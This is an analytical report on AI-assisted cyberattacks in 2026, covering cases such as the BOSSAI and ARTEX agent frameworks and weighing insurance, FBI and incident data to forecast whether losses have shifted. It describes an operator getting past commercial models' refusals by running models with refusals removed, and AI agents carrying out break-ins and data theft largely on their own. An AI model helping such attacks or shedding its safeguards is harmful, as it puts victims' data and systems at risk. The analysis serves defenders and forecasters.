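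One person in Taiwan built BOSSAI, a set of 12 agents with different roles, and aimed it at hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The security company Acronis could examine the operator's whole set-up, so its November 2026 report, *BOSSAI*, is unusually detailed. Acronis confirmed break-ins only at universities and emergency services, where the agents took medical and personal data.

The operator's main difficulty was finding a model that would carry out the attacks. Commercial models helped build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to look for weaknesses or exploit them. Chinese open models also refused, some with lectures about the law. The operator resorted to running, on local computers, models whose refusals had been removed. These were weaker, made many mistakes, and produced more data than one person could read. Because the operator had told the agents not to ask questions,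 they decided on their own what to skip, including a Honduran military base, which they treated as outside their assignment.

The refusals conflict with the FBI's finding that DeepSeek's models refused few requests. The models were different, and the requests probably were too. Safeguards made this operator's work much harder and the results much worse, but they protect less if attackers can switch to a provider with weaker ones.

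In September 2026 an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware gang broke into a British school's network and spread from there to other schools. Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, argues from the timing of the commands that a person and an AI model shared the work. When a command failed, a new version followed 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the change was one word or a complete rewrite. Moving to a new task took minutes. A person writing by hand would normally need longer for a rewrite, so Baciu suggests that the person chose the tasks and the model handled the retries.

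That is a reasonable inference but not proof. Baciu's firm, Bitdefender, had no access to the attacker's computer, so it can't identify the model or rule out that a person was copying text to and from a chatbot. Apart from the ransomware, the attacker relied mostly on tools that come with Windows, and Baciu found nothing new in the rest. This fits the NCSC's description. Only this case of the three involves ransomware, and a human still seems to have been directing the attack.

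Three investigations in Japan show the same range of AI use. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports that the security company TrendAI examined servers that three sets of attackers had left exposed. One group used CyberStrikeAI with 44 agents to probe at least 19 organisations in October, and the software wrote a report on each in the same format. In the second case, a person led the attack and used a language model to plan and program. In the third, an experienced operator used AI only to develop tools. TrendAI concluded that AI had enlarged the attackers' workforce but that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors".

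The attack closest to full automation in this period happened in July 2026, before most people had heard of ARTEX, and withdrawing one framework would not have prevented it. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that agents mapped 21 connected Taiwanese government systems, took over more than 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days.

### 154 frameworks

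Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, counted 154 open-source AI attack frameworks as of 18 November. Published reports linked 14 of them (about 9 per cent) to real attacks by 26 groups, and seven (under 5 per cent) to confirmed breaches.

The true shares are probably higher, because investigators can't always tell which framework an attacker used. A framework runs on the attacker's server and leaves no program of its own on the victim's computer. The concentration is still plausible, since a few products dominated the exploit kit market and ARTEX already has far more visible consoles than any other framework that Intezer measured. The number of new frameworks is a poor measure of danger, as the number of malware variants was.

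### Comparison with the earlier kits

The table compares four predictions about a new tool, based on the five earlier kits, with what was known about ARTEX and similar frameworks by early December 2026.

| Prediction | Evidence so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts rise before losses do | Consoles multiplied and the NCSC saw more attacks; no loss figures for these attacks | Fits, but it is early |
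| After a leak many people have the tool, few earn much, and suppliers of the missing parts profit | Thousands of copies; a paid version; illegal resellers of AI access | Partly fits; earnings unknown |
| Losses rise when something removes the limiting step | The frameworks reach data theft; one campaign attacked identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges | Undecided |
| Defences that a platform imposes on everyone work best | Most weaknesses belong to individual organisations; some AI models refuse to help | Harder to apply than before |

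The most obvious parallel with earlier crimeware is that withdrawing the code didn't stop ARTEX, just as police seizures didn't stop booters. Attackers have also taken over work that others did for legitimate reasons, as exploit-kit developers did with published research. As with the kits, users still have to supply whatever the tool lacks, which for the BOSSAI operator was a capable model and the time to read what the agents produced.

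Detecting ARTEX may resemble detecting the viruses that used Dark Avenger's Mutation Engine. A scanner that recognised the engine could detect every virus that used it, including new ones. Different copies of ARTEX also behave in similar ways, so a defender who recognises the behaviour can detect versions that nobody has catalogued. Lists of suspicious internet addresses are of limited use because ARTEX's agents can replace a blocked address within minutes. Detection by behaviour will become less effective if developers make the agents quieter or more varied.

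A copy of ARTEX can improve without any work on ARTEX itself, because its user can connect it to a better model, whereas a leaked copy of Blackhole soon went out of date. The copies that ran on cheap models in autumn 2026 could improve a great deal once open-weight models catch up with those that solved Zero Energy. Somebody would still have to maintain the framework, but thousands of people have the code.

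Automatic browser updates worked against exploit kits, but no similar remedy exists for AI attack frameworks. The FBI describes attacks that combine several small configuration mistakes, often in neglected systems such as supplier portals, and no company can correct those mistakes for everyone. AI companies are the closest equivalent to browser makers, but attackers can avoid their controls by downloading a model or using stolen API keys.

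State-backed groups were not important customers in any of the five earlier cases, but both they and criminals use ARTEX. Espionage may do its victims great harm without producing a ransom or a fraudulent transfer, so it would not appear in the loss records that were decisive in the cases of bank theft and ransomware. Spending on defence would be a better indicator of that harm.

Whether ordinary criminals gain as much depends mainly on cashing out. Breaking in was already cheap, and nothing in the South Korean or Commission attacks suggests a new way of turning access into money. The attempts on cryptocurrency exchanges are more worrying in this respect, though they involved far less of the hacking ARTEX is known for. If faked video reliably passes identity checks, a gang could open accounts without recruiting a person for each one, so it would need fewer money mules.

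## Indicators that would show a real shift

By early December 2026 neither the FBI nor Britain's NCSC had put a figure on victims' losses from ARTEX and similar frameworks. Until someone does, harm has to be judged from other measurements, some of which track it much more closely than others. The weakest count what attackers own or talk about. Middling ones measure how quickly and how widely attackers use software flaws. The strongest measure the number of successful attacks and the cost per attack, which are multiplied in the loss identity to give total losses.

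Analysts should set thresholds before they see the data, because almost any number can look alarming afterwards. The thresholds suggested here are judgement calls. An indicator would have to stay past its threshold for a year to show a real shift.

### Tools, mentions and exploit code

Counts of malware variants, forum mentions and AI attack tools are the weakest indicators, because they can rise sharply without any effect on victims. Hughes and colleagues found that forum users talked far more about AI in early 2026, but their behavior changed much less.

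Public exploit code is a newer example. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 published exploits and write-ups by mid-August, a pace that would put the year about 40 per cent above 2025. But the most common reason VulnCheck rejects a GitHub entry is that it contains no exploit code. Many of these entries are AI-written descriptions or placeholders.

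Victims' mentions of AI are also a poor indicator. *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026), from the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs, found that references to AI in scam reports had risen about 25-fold since 2022, but roughly half of the increase came from victims who had asked a chatbot about a scam.

### Time to exploit

Time to exploit is the interval between a flaw's disclosure and its first known use in an attack. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 flaws that attackers exploited between late 2024 and mid-2026. Attackers began exploiting 36 per cent of them within a day of publication, another 27 per cent within a week, and another 22 per cent within a month. Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports the security firm Rapid7's figure of 71 per cent within a week for the third quarter of 2026.

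Attackers may not have become any faster between the two studies. If a flaw disclosed in August is first exploited in December, the attack can't appear in an October report, so recent data over-represent fast attacks. If CrowdSec had counted only attacks within a month of disclosure, the share that came within a week would have been 74 per cent (63 divided by 85) instead of 63 per cent. Almost all of CrowdSec's data also come from before ARTEX, so fast exploitation is not new.

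Faster attacks would make little difference to most organisations. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers already use. An organisation that takes 87 days is exposed for 80 days if attacks begin on day 7 and for 86 days if they begin on day 1. Speed matters far more to organisations that patch within a few days. A sensible threshold for CrowdSec's one-day share would therefore be 60 per cent, up from 36, because even prompt patching would then usually come too late.

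### Exploited flaws and zero-days

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counts the flaws that attackers use. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) gives the totals as 141 from January to August 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose from 10.6 to 17.6.

Zero-days rose from about 8 a month to 11. The remaining flaws, which attackers began to use only after disclosure, rose from about 2.6 a month to 6.6. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to turn published fixes and announcements into exploits. That would better explain the growth in already-disclosed flaws than the growth in zero-days.

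The number of exploited flaws can also rise because defenders find more flaws. Monthly disclosures doubled in 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. If attackers exploit a constant share of disclosed flaws, the number they exploit doubles too, even if their abilities haven't improved. In 2026 they exploited only about one disclosed flaw in 431. A real shift would require both twice the 2025 rate, or about 21 exploited flaws and 16 zero-days a month, and a rise in the share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit.

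The US agency CISA keeps a public list of known exploited vulnerabilities, which is a useful cross-check. But CISA can add an old flaw whenever it learns of an attack, so a month with many additions may not have had many attacks. Neither count measures the number of victims per flaw.

### Time from entry to control

Some ARTEX users went from choosing a target to administrator-level access in under three hours, but a few fast cases don't establish an average. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) likewise describes attackers compromising several systems within minutes but gives no measurements. The useful figure would be one response firm's median attack time across all its cases, and a fall by half within a year would indicate a real shift. Better record-keeping can distort even that figure, because investigators with fuller logs find earlier signs of entry, which makes attacks appear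 slower than before.

### Insurance claims

Insurers know how many policies they have sold, so they can calculate claims per policy (frequency). Multiplying this by the average cost of a claim (severity) gives the cost per policy. This is close to the measure needed to test for a shift, although it leaves out everyone without insurance.

Coalition (2026), an insurer with more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries, reported that claim frequency rose by 3 per cent in 2025 while the average cost per claim fell by 19 per cent, so the cost per policy fell by about 17 per cent. *AI Is Changing Cybercrime* (Woods, 2026), an article on the insurer's claims, reports that frequency had been fairly stable since 2022. American insurers received more than 56,000 cyber claims in 2025, up 20 per cent, but a total can grow because more companies buy insurance. A reasonable threshold for a real shift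 is a full year in which claim frequency and cost per policy are both 25 per cent above their 2022–25 averages.

Sano (2026) reports in *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Drive Claims Surge at Japan Insurers* that Tokio Marine received three times its usual number of claim notifications in October 2026. Sompo's claims were 2.5 times their average for the year to September. Still, Tokio Marine expected its losses to stay within its annual plan. A notification is only a warning of a possible claim, and payouts follow months later. Companies may also send more notifications when attacks are in the news.

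Marsh, an insurance broker, has the closest thing to a count of incidents per organisation. Its clients reported 105 incidents in the last two weeks of October and 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). The gap could still be due to chance, because incidents often aren't independent. One attack on a software supplier can affect dozens of its customers. If incidents were independent, chance alone would hardly ever produce a gap this large. Two fortnights also can't establish a trend, so the threshold for this indicator is a year at double the May rate.

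The price of cyber insurance is a slower indicator because insurers set prices after seeing claims. GlobalData, a research company, expects worldwide cyber premiums to rise by 6.9 per cent in 2026 and 10 per cent in 2027. These figures measure total sales, which grow when more companies buy cover, even if prices stay the same. Underhill (2026), in *Coalition*, reports the insurer's warning that AI attacks could push premiums up, but that is a forecast. A 25 per cent rise in the price of unchanged cover would indicate a real shift, though competition between insurers could hide such a shift for a year or two.

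Insurance claims labeled as AI-related are of little use as an indicator. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that companies rank AI as their second-biggest risk, but that it is not among the top 20 causes in the insurer Allianz's claims data. Most insurers have no system for recording AI's role in a loss, so total claims are the better measure.

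### Losses reported to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, up 17 per cent, with losses of $20.877 billion, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions* (2026). AARP, an organisation for older Americans, puts the rise in losses at 26 per cent. ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams* gives 288,000 complaints for 2015, which implies average growth of about 13 per cent a year. Complaints grew only slightly faster than that in 2025, so a real shift would require complaints and losses both to grow by more than 40 per cent in a year and then stay high.

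The FBI's report for 2025 was the first to cover AI-related scams separately, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). Victims lost $893 million to these scams, about 4 per cent of all losses. Even if none of the scams would have happened without AI, they would account for only about a fifth of that year's increase in losses. The reported figure will probably grow as victims and officials get used to the new category, even if criminals use AI no more than before.

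IC3 is a poor source on ransomware. Security Point Break (2026) reports losses of $32.3 million, a small fraction of the ransoms that Chainalysis traced in the same year, because many victims leave out the cost of downtime and repairs. A single large theft can also distort any total. On 29 October 2026 hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, equal to 29 per cent of all losses IC3 recorded in 2025.

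### The surge of October 2026

Security companies call that month "Black October". Reuters surveyed 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms about it, and most reported large increases in breaches. The figures below come from Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026).

| Company | October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | Attacks tripled | October 2025 |
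| Cisco | Incidents more than doubled | 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents up 72% | October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | Incidents up 60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Incidents up 41%, severe ones level | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents up 27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos | Incidents flat, billable hours up 23% | October 2025 |
| Huntress | Incidents flat | October 2025 |

The seven companies that compared October with a year earlier had a median rise of 41 per cent, which is large but much smaller than the stories of overload suggest. On 29 October Sygnia, an Israeli company, turned away as many victims as it had from January to June.

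Once a firm is at capacity, the number of victims it turns away rises much faster than the number of attacks. If a firm can take 100 cases a month and 101 victims ask for help, it turns away one. If demand then grows by 40 per cent to 141, it turns away 41. Request counts can also exaggerate the rise in attacks, because a victim that one firm turns away will call another and be counted again. This may explain part of the threefold increase in requests at Wiz, a cloud security company. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) also lists newly found flaws and false alarms as causes of overload.

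AI's share of the surge is uncertain. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Rapid7 found AI in just 8 per cent of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter. If AI caused all of Rapid7's 41 per cent rise, AI attacks must have made up at least 29 per cent of its October cases. That is possible, since investigators often can't see AI use and ARTEX was spreading quickly by October, but nobody has shown it.

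There are signs that the rise could last. Max Henderson, Kroll's head of incident response, said in late October that every month of 2026 had brought more attacks than the one before, even after the arrest of an alleged leader of the ShinyHunters gang. Hinton (2026), in *Every Month This Year Has Brought More Attacks, Kroll's Incident Chief Says*, points out that Kroll sells incident response, but also cites GuidePoint Security, another seller, which counted 2,760 victims listed on ransomware gangs' leak sites in the third quarter, 75 per cent more than a year earlier.

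However, ARTEX users mostly exploit old and neglected weaknesses. Agents may exhaust the easy targets within months, after which attacks would fall to the rate at which organisations make new mistakes. Rapid7's count of severe incidents stayed level, and no insurer has reported a matching rise in payouts.

The October figures, together with the NCSC's "marked rise", are good evidence of a surge in incidents, but one month is too short to establish a shift. The evidence that losses rose is weak, though there is somewhat better evidence that defence costs did. Sophos's staff billed 23 per cent more hours for the same number of incidents, and organisations elsewhere competed for responders who had no time to spare.

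### Prices and criminals' labour

Underground prices indicate what criminals are short of. The price of network access has fallen steeply, so access is evidently not scarce. Henderson said the hardest jobs ten years ago were building the encryption program and laundering the money. Data theft has made encryption optional, but laundering is still hard.

By August 2026, TRM Labs had seen no AI used to move ransoms between cryptocurrency addresses, probably because ordinary software already automates this. Converting cryptocurrency into ordinary money is harder because it requires an exchange account that passes identity checks or a network of money mules. Some criminals already sell AI-generated identity documents to get past these checks.

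The fee that launderers charge would be the most informative price to track, but no one seems to publish it regularly. A falling fee would be ambiguous by itself, because launderers also cut their fees when gangs bring them less money. If the fee halved while the amount laundered grew, cashing out would have become easier, which would be more worrying than any count of break-ins.

Criminals' own time may now be scarce too. Sygnia's chief executive described an American company that agreed to pay a ransom in October. When the company tried to pay, the gang replied that it was too busy and would return "when we have capacity". This is one anecdote from a company that sells incident response, but if it is accurate, the gang had more victims than its members could handle, and further break-ins would have earned it nothing.

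A shortage of negotiators is probably easier to overcome than a shortage of mules. Snape (2026), in *Ransomware's new AI tactic could inflate cyber claims*, reports that established gangs have begun sending victims AI-written analyses of the victims' legal liabilities. The practice was not widespread in July, but it automates part of the pressure on victims. Extortion was not yet fully automated. In the JadePuffer attack that month, an AI agent carried out every technical step from reconnaissance to encryption, but the victim had no reliable way to pay. Rapid7 (2026) similarly concludes that AI makes criminals' work easier without replacing them.

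The number of victims per gang is a rough measure of the work that follows a break-in. GuidePoint counted 112 active groups in the third quarter, with an average of about 25 listed victims each. If that average doubled, gangs would probably have automated much of this work, though it could also rise because gangs repost old victims.

### Small organisations against large ones

A human attacker who has to spend days on each victim will prefer large companies. AI agents reduce the work per victim, so if they really help attackers, claims should rise most among small organisations, which previously weren't worth the effort. If investigators are only relabelling ordinary crime, more claims from both large and small organisations will carry an AI label, but the totals won't change.

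Suppose that small and large firms each make 100 claims a year, and investigators label ten in each group as AI-related.

| | Small firms: claims (labelled AI) | Large firms: claims (labelled AI) |
|---|---|---|
| This year | 100 (10) | 100 (10) |
| Next year, with real uplift | 150 (60) | 110 (20) |
| Next year, with relabelling only | 100 (60) | 100 (60) |

AI-labelled claims rise from 20 to 80 with real uplift and from 20 to 120 with relabelling, so the more alarming increase would occur in the case with no real uplift.

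Chubb, a large insurer, publishes claims per 100 policies by size of company.

| Region | Small, 2020 | Small, 2024 | Small, 2025 | Large, 2024 | Large, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and UK | 1.58 | 0.85 | 1.58 | 2.31 | 1.75 |
| United States | 2.55 | 1.21 | 1.39 | 15.16 | 9.95 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 12.98 | 14.22 |

The European figures for 2025 rose 86 per cent for small firms and fell by about a quarter for large ones. This looks like uplift from AI, but the rise only returned small firms to their 2020 level, before criminals had chatbots. In the United States, most of the change was a fall among large companies, which better defences could explain. Australia and New Zealand show no such pattern.

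Claim frequency also leaves out cost. Chubb's *2026 EMEA Cyber Claims Report* (2026) shows that the average claim by a large European company roughly doubled in 2025, so the cost per large policy rose by about half despite fewer claims. All these figures end before agentic frameworks came into use, so the 2026 figures will be a much better test.

### Attacks that AI speeds up

AI should also affect some crimes more than others. Language models are good at writing convincing messages and reading through stolen inboxes, both of which are part of business email compromise, but they are much less help to someone stealing a laptop. If the uplift is real, claims for email compromise should rise relative to claims for crimes like laptop theft. Relabelling would leave the mix of claims unchanged.

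Coalition's insurance claims partly fit the idea that AI is helping attackers. The frequency of email compromise rose 15 per cent in 2025, but fraudulent transfers of funds fell 18 per cent. Woods reports a 30 per cent rise in email compromise in late 2025 that continued into 2026, and sees growing evidence that AI contributed. He cites EvilTokens, an AI-assisted phishing service, but it appeared in February 2026, too late to have started the rise. Some of the rise may also come from companies monitoring their email better and so discovering more break-ins.

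The financial effect was small at first. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* reports that email compromise made up 31 per cent of Coalition's claims in 2025, so a 30 per cent rise in email compromise adds only about 9 per cent to total claims. The average loss per email compromise claim also fell 28 per cent that year, to $27,000.

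Cryptocurrency theft shows a similar split between the type of attack that grew fastest and the type that caused the largest losses. TRM Labs counted 201 hacks in the first half of 2026, up from 83 a year earlier. Much of the increase came from attacks on flaws in published code, which language models can analyse quickly. But 4 per cent of the hacks caused about 75 per cent of the losses, and the two largest began with attackers deceiving people. AI may have helped with the deception.

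### Readings in early December 2026

| Indicator | Latest reading | Threshold for a break, lasting a year | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variants, mentions, number of tools | Public exploit code heading for a 40% rise in 2026 | None | Too far from harm to use |
| Time to exploit | 71% of exploitation within a week, Q3 2026 | 60% of exploited flaws attacked within a day | Fast, but it already was |
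| Exploited flaws | 17.6 a month, January–August 2026 | 21 a month and a rising share of disclosures | Rising, below threshold |
| Zero-days | 11 a month, January–August 2026 | 16 a month | Rising, below threshold |
| Entry to control | Under 3 hours in some ARTEX attacks | One firm's median falls by half | No verdict without a median |
| Insurance claims | Cost per policy down 17% in 2025; notifications at two Japanese insurers 2.5–3 times normal in October 2026 | Frequency and cost per policy 25% above 2022–25 | No shift by the end of 2025; a surge since |
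| Incidents per organisation | 105 a fortnight among Marsh clients, against 48 in May 2026 | Double the May rate | Past the threshold, for too short a time |
| IC3 complaints and losses | Up 17% and 26% in 2025 | Both up 40% | Below threshold; too old to cover agents |
| Cost of cover | Total premiums forecast to rise 6.9% in 2026 | Same cover costs 25% more | No break, but prices lag |
| Price of network access | $439 in 2026, down from about $1,400 in 2023 | None, since access is already cheap | Break-ins are not the bottleneck |
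| Laundering fees | No regular series | Fee halves while volume grows | Unknown, and the most important gap |
| Criminals' labour | About 25 listed victims per gang, Q3 2026 | 50 per gang | Possibly a new bottleneck |
| Small against large | European small firms' claims up 86% in 2025, large firms' down 24% | Small firms pull away in several regions | Fits uplift in Europe only |
| AI-assisted against other crimes | Email compromise up 30% in late 2025 | Email compromise pulls away in both number and cost | Fits uplift in number, not in cost |

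## Making a forecast from the precedents

A useful forecast needs a number, a source and a date. "Will AI overwhelm defenders?" is a poor question to forecast because people could argue indefinitely about what counts as overwhelming. Many published expectations are just as vague. In a World Economic Forum survey, 94 per cent of respondents expected AI to be the most significant driver of change in cybersecurity in 2026, an expectation that no measurement could refute.

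### A question about 2027

One question that meets this test is whether the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) will report more than $50 billion in losses for 2027. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) charts the annual totals back to 2001. The FBI publishes each year's total the following spring, so the answer should be available by about April 2028. If the FBI later revises the total, the first figure counts.

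The threshold is one and a half times what losses would be if the earlier trend continued. Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to $20.9 billion in 2025, or about 27 per cent a year. Two more years at that rate would bring them to $33.4 billion, which puts the threshold at $50 billion. Growth averaged 38 per cent a year from 2020, when losses were $4.2 billion according to CyberScoop, and that rate would put the threshold near $60 billion. But complaints jumped during the COVID-19 pandemic, as ASIS International points out, so the shorter period is probably the better guide.

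On Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, 35 people considered a similar question, whether the losses IC3 reported for 2022 would pass a set level. Their final combined forecast was an 81 per cent chance, and the losses did pass that level.

Reported losses can also grow because more victims complain. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) cites an IC3 chief's statement that only 10 to 12 per cent of American victims complained in 2016. If that share rose from 10 to 15 per cent, reported losses would grow by half without any additional crime. The paper estimates worldwide damage at about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and concludes that nobody could directly detect a gradual increase due to AI in such data. A threshold of $50 billion helps avoid mistaking small distortions for a real shift, but a real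 shift could easily fall short of it.

### Laplace's rule

Ransomware-as-a-service is the one clear shift in losses among the five earlier cases. The simple share, one in five, is a risky starting probability when there are so few cases. If none of the five had raised losses, the share would be zero, and no later evidence could ever raise it. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this problem. If *s* of *n* past cases ended in a shift, the probability that the next one will is

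(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

The rule follows from assuming that, before anyone looks at the cases, every long-run share of shifts from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. It has the same effect as adding two imaginary cases, one that caused a shift and one that didn't. With one shift in five cases, the estimate is 2/7, or 29 per cent. If exploit kits also count as a shift, it is 3/7, or 43 per cent.

These numbers are rough. With one shift in five, the same assumption gives a 90 per cent chance that the long-run share is between 6 and 58 per cent.

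The count is open to dispute. Exploit kits belong in it only if a rise of several years counts as lasting, and they overlap with ransomware. Adding ten forgotten kits that changed nothing would cut the 29 per cent to 12. Some of the absorbed tools probably made defence more expensive. This doesn't affect a forecast of losses, but a forecast of defence costs would need its own count. If three of the five absorbed tools raised those costs, that forecast would start at 57 per cent.

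### Updating on autumn 2026

The starting probability leaves out everything known about AI attacks. To add the evidence from autumn 2026, a forecaster converts the probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and multiplies them by the chance of seeing that evidence if AI is causing a lasting shift, divided by the chance of seeing it if the rise is a passing surge.

Suppose that reports like those of October and November had a 60 per cent chance of appearing under a lasting shift and a 20 per cent chance otherwise. The factor is then three. A probability of 2/7 means odds of 2 to 5, or 0.4, and the update is

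0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and 1.2/(1 + 1.2) = 55 per cent

Starting from 3/7, the odds go from 0.75 to 2.25, which is 69 per cent.

| Factor | One shift in five | Two shifts in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the evidence does not discriminate) | 29% | 43% |
| 3 | 55% | 69% |
| 10 | 80% | 88% |

The factor of three is a judgement. Someone who thinks such a widespread rise in incidents would hardly ever fade might choose ten, while someone who expects agents to run out of neglected systems within months might choose a factor close to one. Insurance prices give some support to the lower factor. 方 (2026) reports in *美國網路犯罪損失飆至210億美元 中小企業保險缺口引警示* that cyber insurance prices fell by about 5 per cent in 2026, after a 13 per cent fall in 2025. However, that report appeared in mid-October, before insurers could have reacted to the surge.

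Applying the factor once for each report would be a mistake, because incident response firms, brokers and insurers often see the same attacks. Three reports, each with a factor of three, would multiply the odds by 27 and raise the probability from 29 to 92 per cent, even though the second and third may add little new evidence.

### The record of AI forecasts

Someone who thinks AI is unlike any crimeware kit could start instead from past forecasts of AI progress, which have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts. Superforecasters (people with the best records in predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still guessed too low. Only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated progress, and only slightly.

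Some of the misses were very large. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94 per cent by September.

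These forecasts are mostly about what AI can do, while the five kits show what happened to losses after criminals got a new ability. Todd found that most forecasters had correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. Losses may behave more like GDP than like test scores, since they also depend on victims, banks and police. But AI companies' revenue also beat most forecasts, so people can adopt a tool very quickly when they profit from it, and criminals might do the same.

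Todd's many examples are also less independent than they look, because they cover the same 18 months and one faster trend made most of the forecasts wrong. Todd had corrected his own main mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards. A forecaster who has already made that correction should not raise the estimate again.

One way to combine the two classes is to ask how likely AI is, by the end of 2027, to take over the work that has limited earlier crimes, such as negotiating with victims and cashing out. If it does, the kits are a poor guide and a shift might be 80 per cent likely. If it doesn't, the 55 per cent stands. A forecaster who gives AI a 20 per cent chance of getting that far would arrive at

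0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 55 = 60 per cent

If the chance were 50 per cent, the result would be about 67 per cent. The rival class therefore changes the forecast less than raising the factor from one to ten does.

### From a shift to $50 billion

The total losses reported to IC3 are a poor measure of attacks on companies. Fraud made up about $17 billion of the total in 2025, while a tenfold rise in reported ransomware losses would add only about $0.3 billion. A 60 per cent chance of a shift therefore doesn't imply the same chance that the total will pass $50 billion.

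Losses would also have to grow by 55 per cent a year to reach the threshold, well above the 40 per cent that would already be a warning sign. A reasonable guess is that they have a 30 per cent chance of doing so if AI causes a shift. Without a shift the chance is lower but not negligible, perhaps 10 per cent, because losses grew that fast between 2020 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The forecast is then

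0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 22 per cent

The disputes about the precedents have little effect on the forecast. It is 16 per cent if the chance of a shift is 29 per cent, and 28 per cent if that chance is 88 per cent. Most of the uncertainty is in how well the FBI's total would reflect a shift. Changing that guess from 30 per cent to 50 has a larger effect, raising the forecast from 22 per cent to 34.

Anyone mainly worried about ransomware would do better with another measure, such as whether Chainalysis's first estimate of ransom payments for 2027 will exceed $1.23 billion, 50% more than its first estimate for 2025. Chainalysis usually revises its estimates upward, and comparing first estimates avoids mistaking those revisions for growth.

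### What other forecasters expected

In May and June 2026, before the surge, a panel of AI experts forecast the same FBI total. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their median answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The table compares these medians with the total if growth continues at 27 per cent a year.

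| Losses reported for | Trend continues | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $26bn | $25bn | $31bn |
| 2028 | $42bn | $35bn | $50bn |
| 2031 | $86bn | $46bn | $70bn |

Even with rapid AI progress, the median expert expected smaller losses in 2031 than the simple trend implies. This may be sensible, because growth of 27 per cent a year can't continue for ever, but it may also be another forecast that is too low. The panel gave no figure for 2027, but the midpoint between its answers for 2026 and 2028, in percentage terms, is about $30 billion for slow progress and $39 billion for rapid progress. Both are well below $50 billion, which fits a forecast of 22 per cent better than one of 60 per cent.

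The FBI's total for 2026, due in spring 2027, will be an early but ambiguous test. The two scenarios differ by $6 billion in that year, as much as hackers stole from the exchange Binance in October. If the FBI's total included Binance's losses, that theft alone could make slow progress look rapid.

A narrower question has already closed. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered critical infrastructure in 19 large economies before July 2026. An attack counted if it caused a two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million, but shutdowns by defenders did not count. The crowd's estimate was 15 per cent early in 2026, according to the Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, and 4 per cent at the end. No such attack happened. The final estimate deserves little credit because almost no time was left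 by then. The deadline also fell before attackers began using ARTEX.

Britain's NCSC forecasts in words that correspond to set ranges of probability. In January 2024 it wrote that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks within two years, but it set no threshold, so almost any increase would fit. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, is easier to check. In that report, the agency expected AI to improve existing techniques rather than create new kinds of attack, which matches what it found in November 2026. It also judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027". That judgement now looks too cautious, because an agent carried out every technical step of the JadePuffer attack in July 2026, though it is arguable whether that attack was advanced. The NCSC was right about the kind of attack and probably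 wrong about the speed of automation, much as the two reference classes would suggest.

Risk models instead build up an estimate of harm from its parts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models built for the non-profit SaferAI, including models of phishing, ransomware and espionage. Each multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success, which is the loss identity with total attempts split into the first two factors. Small increases compound, so if AI raised each factor by only 20 per cent, the expected damage would roughly double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

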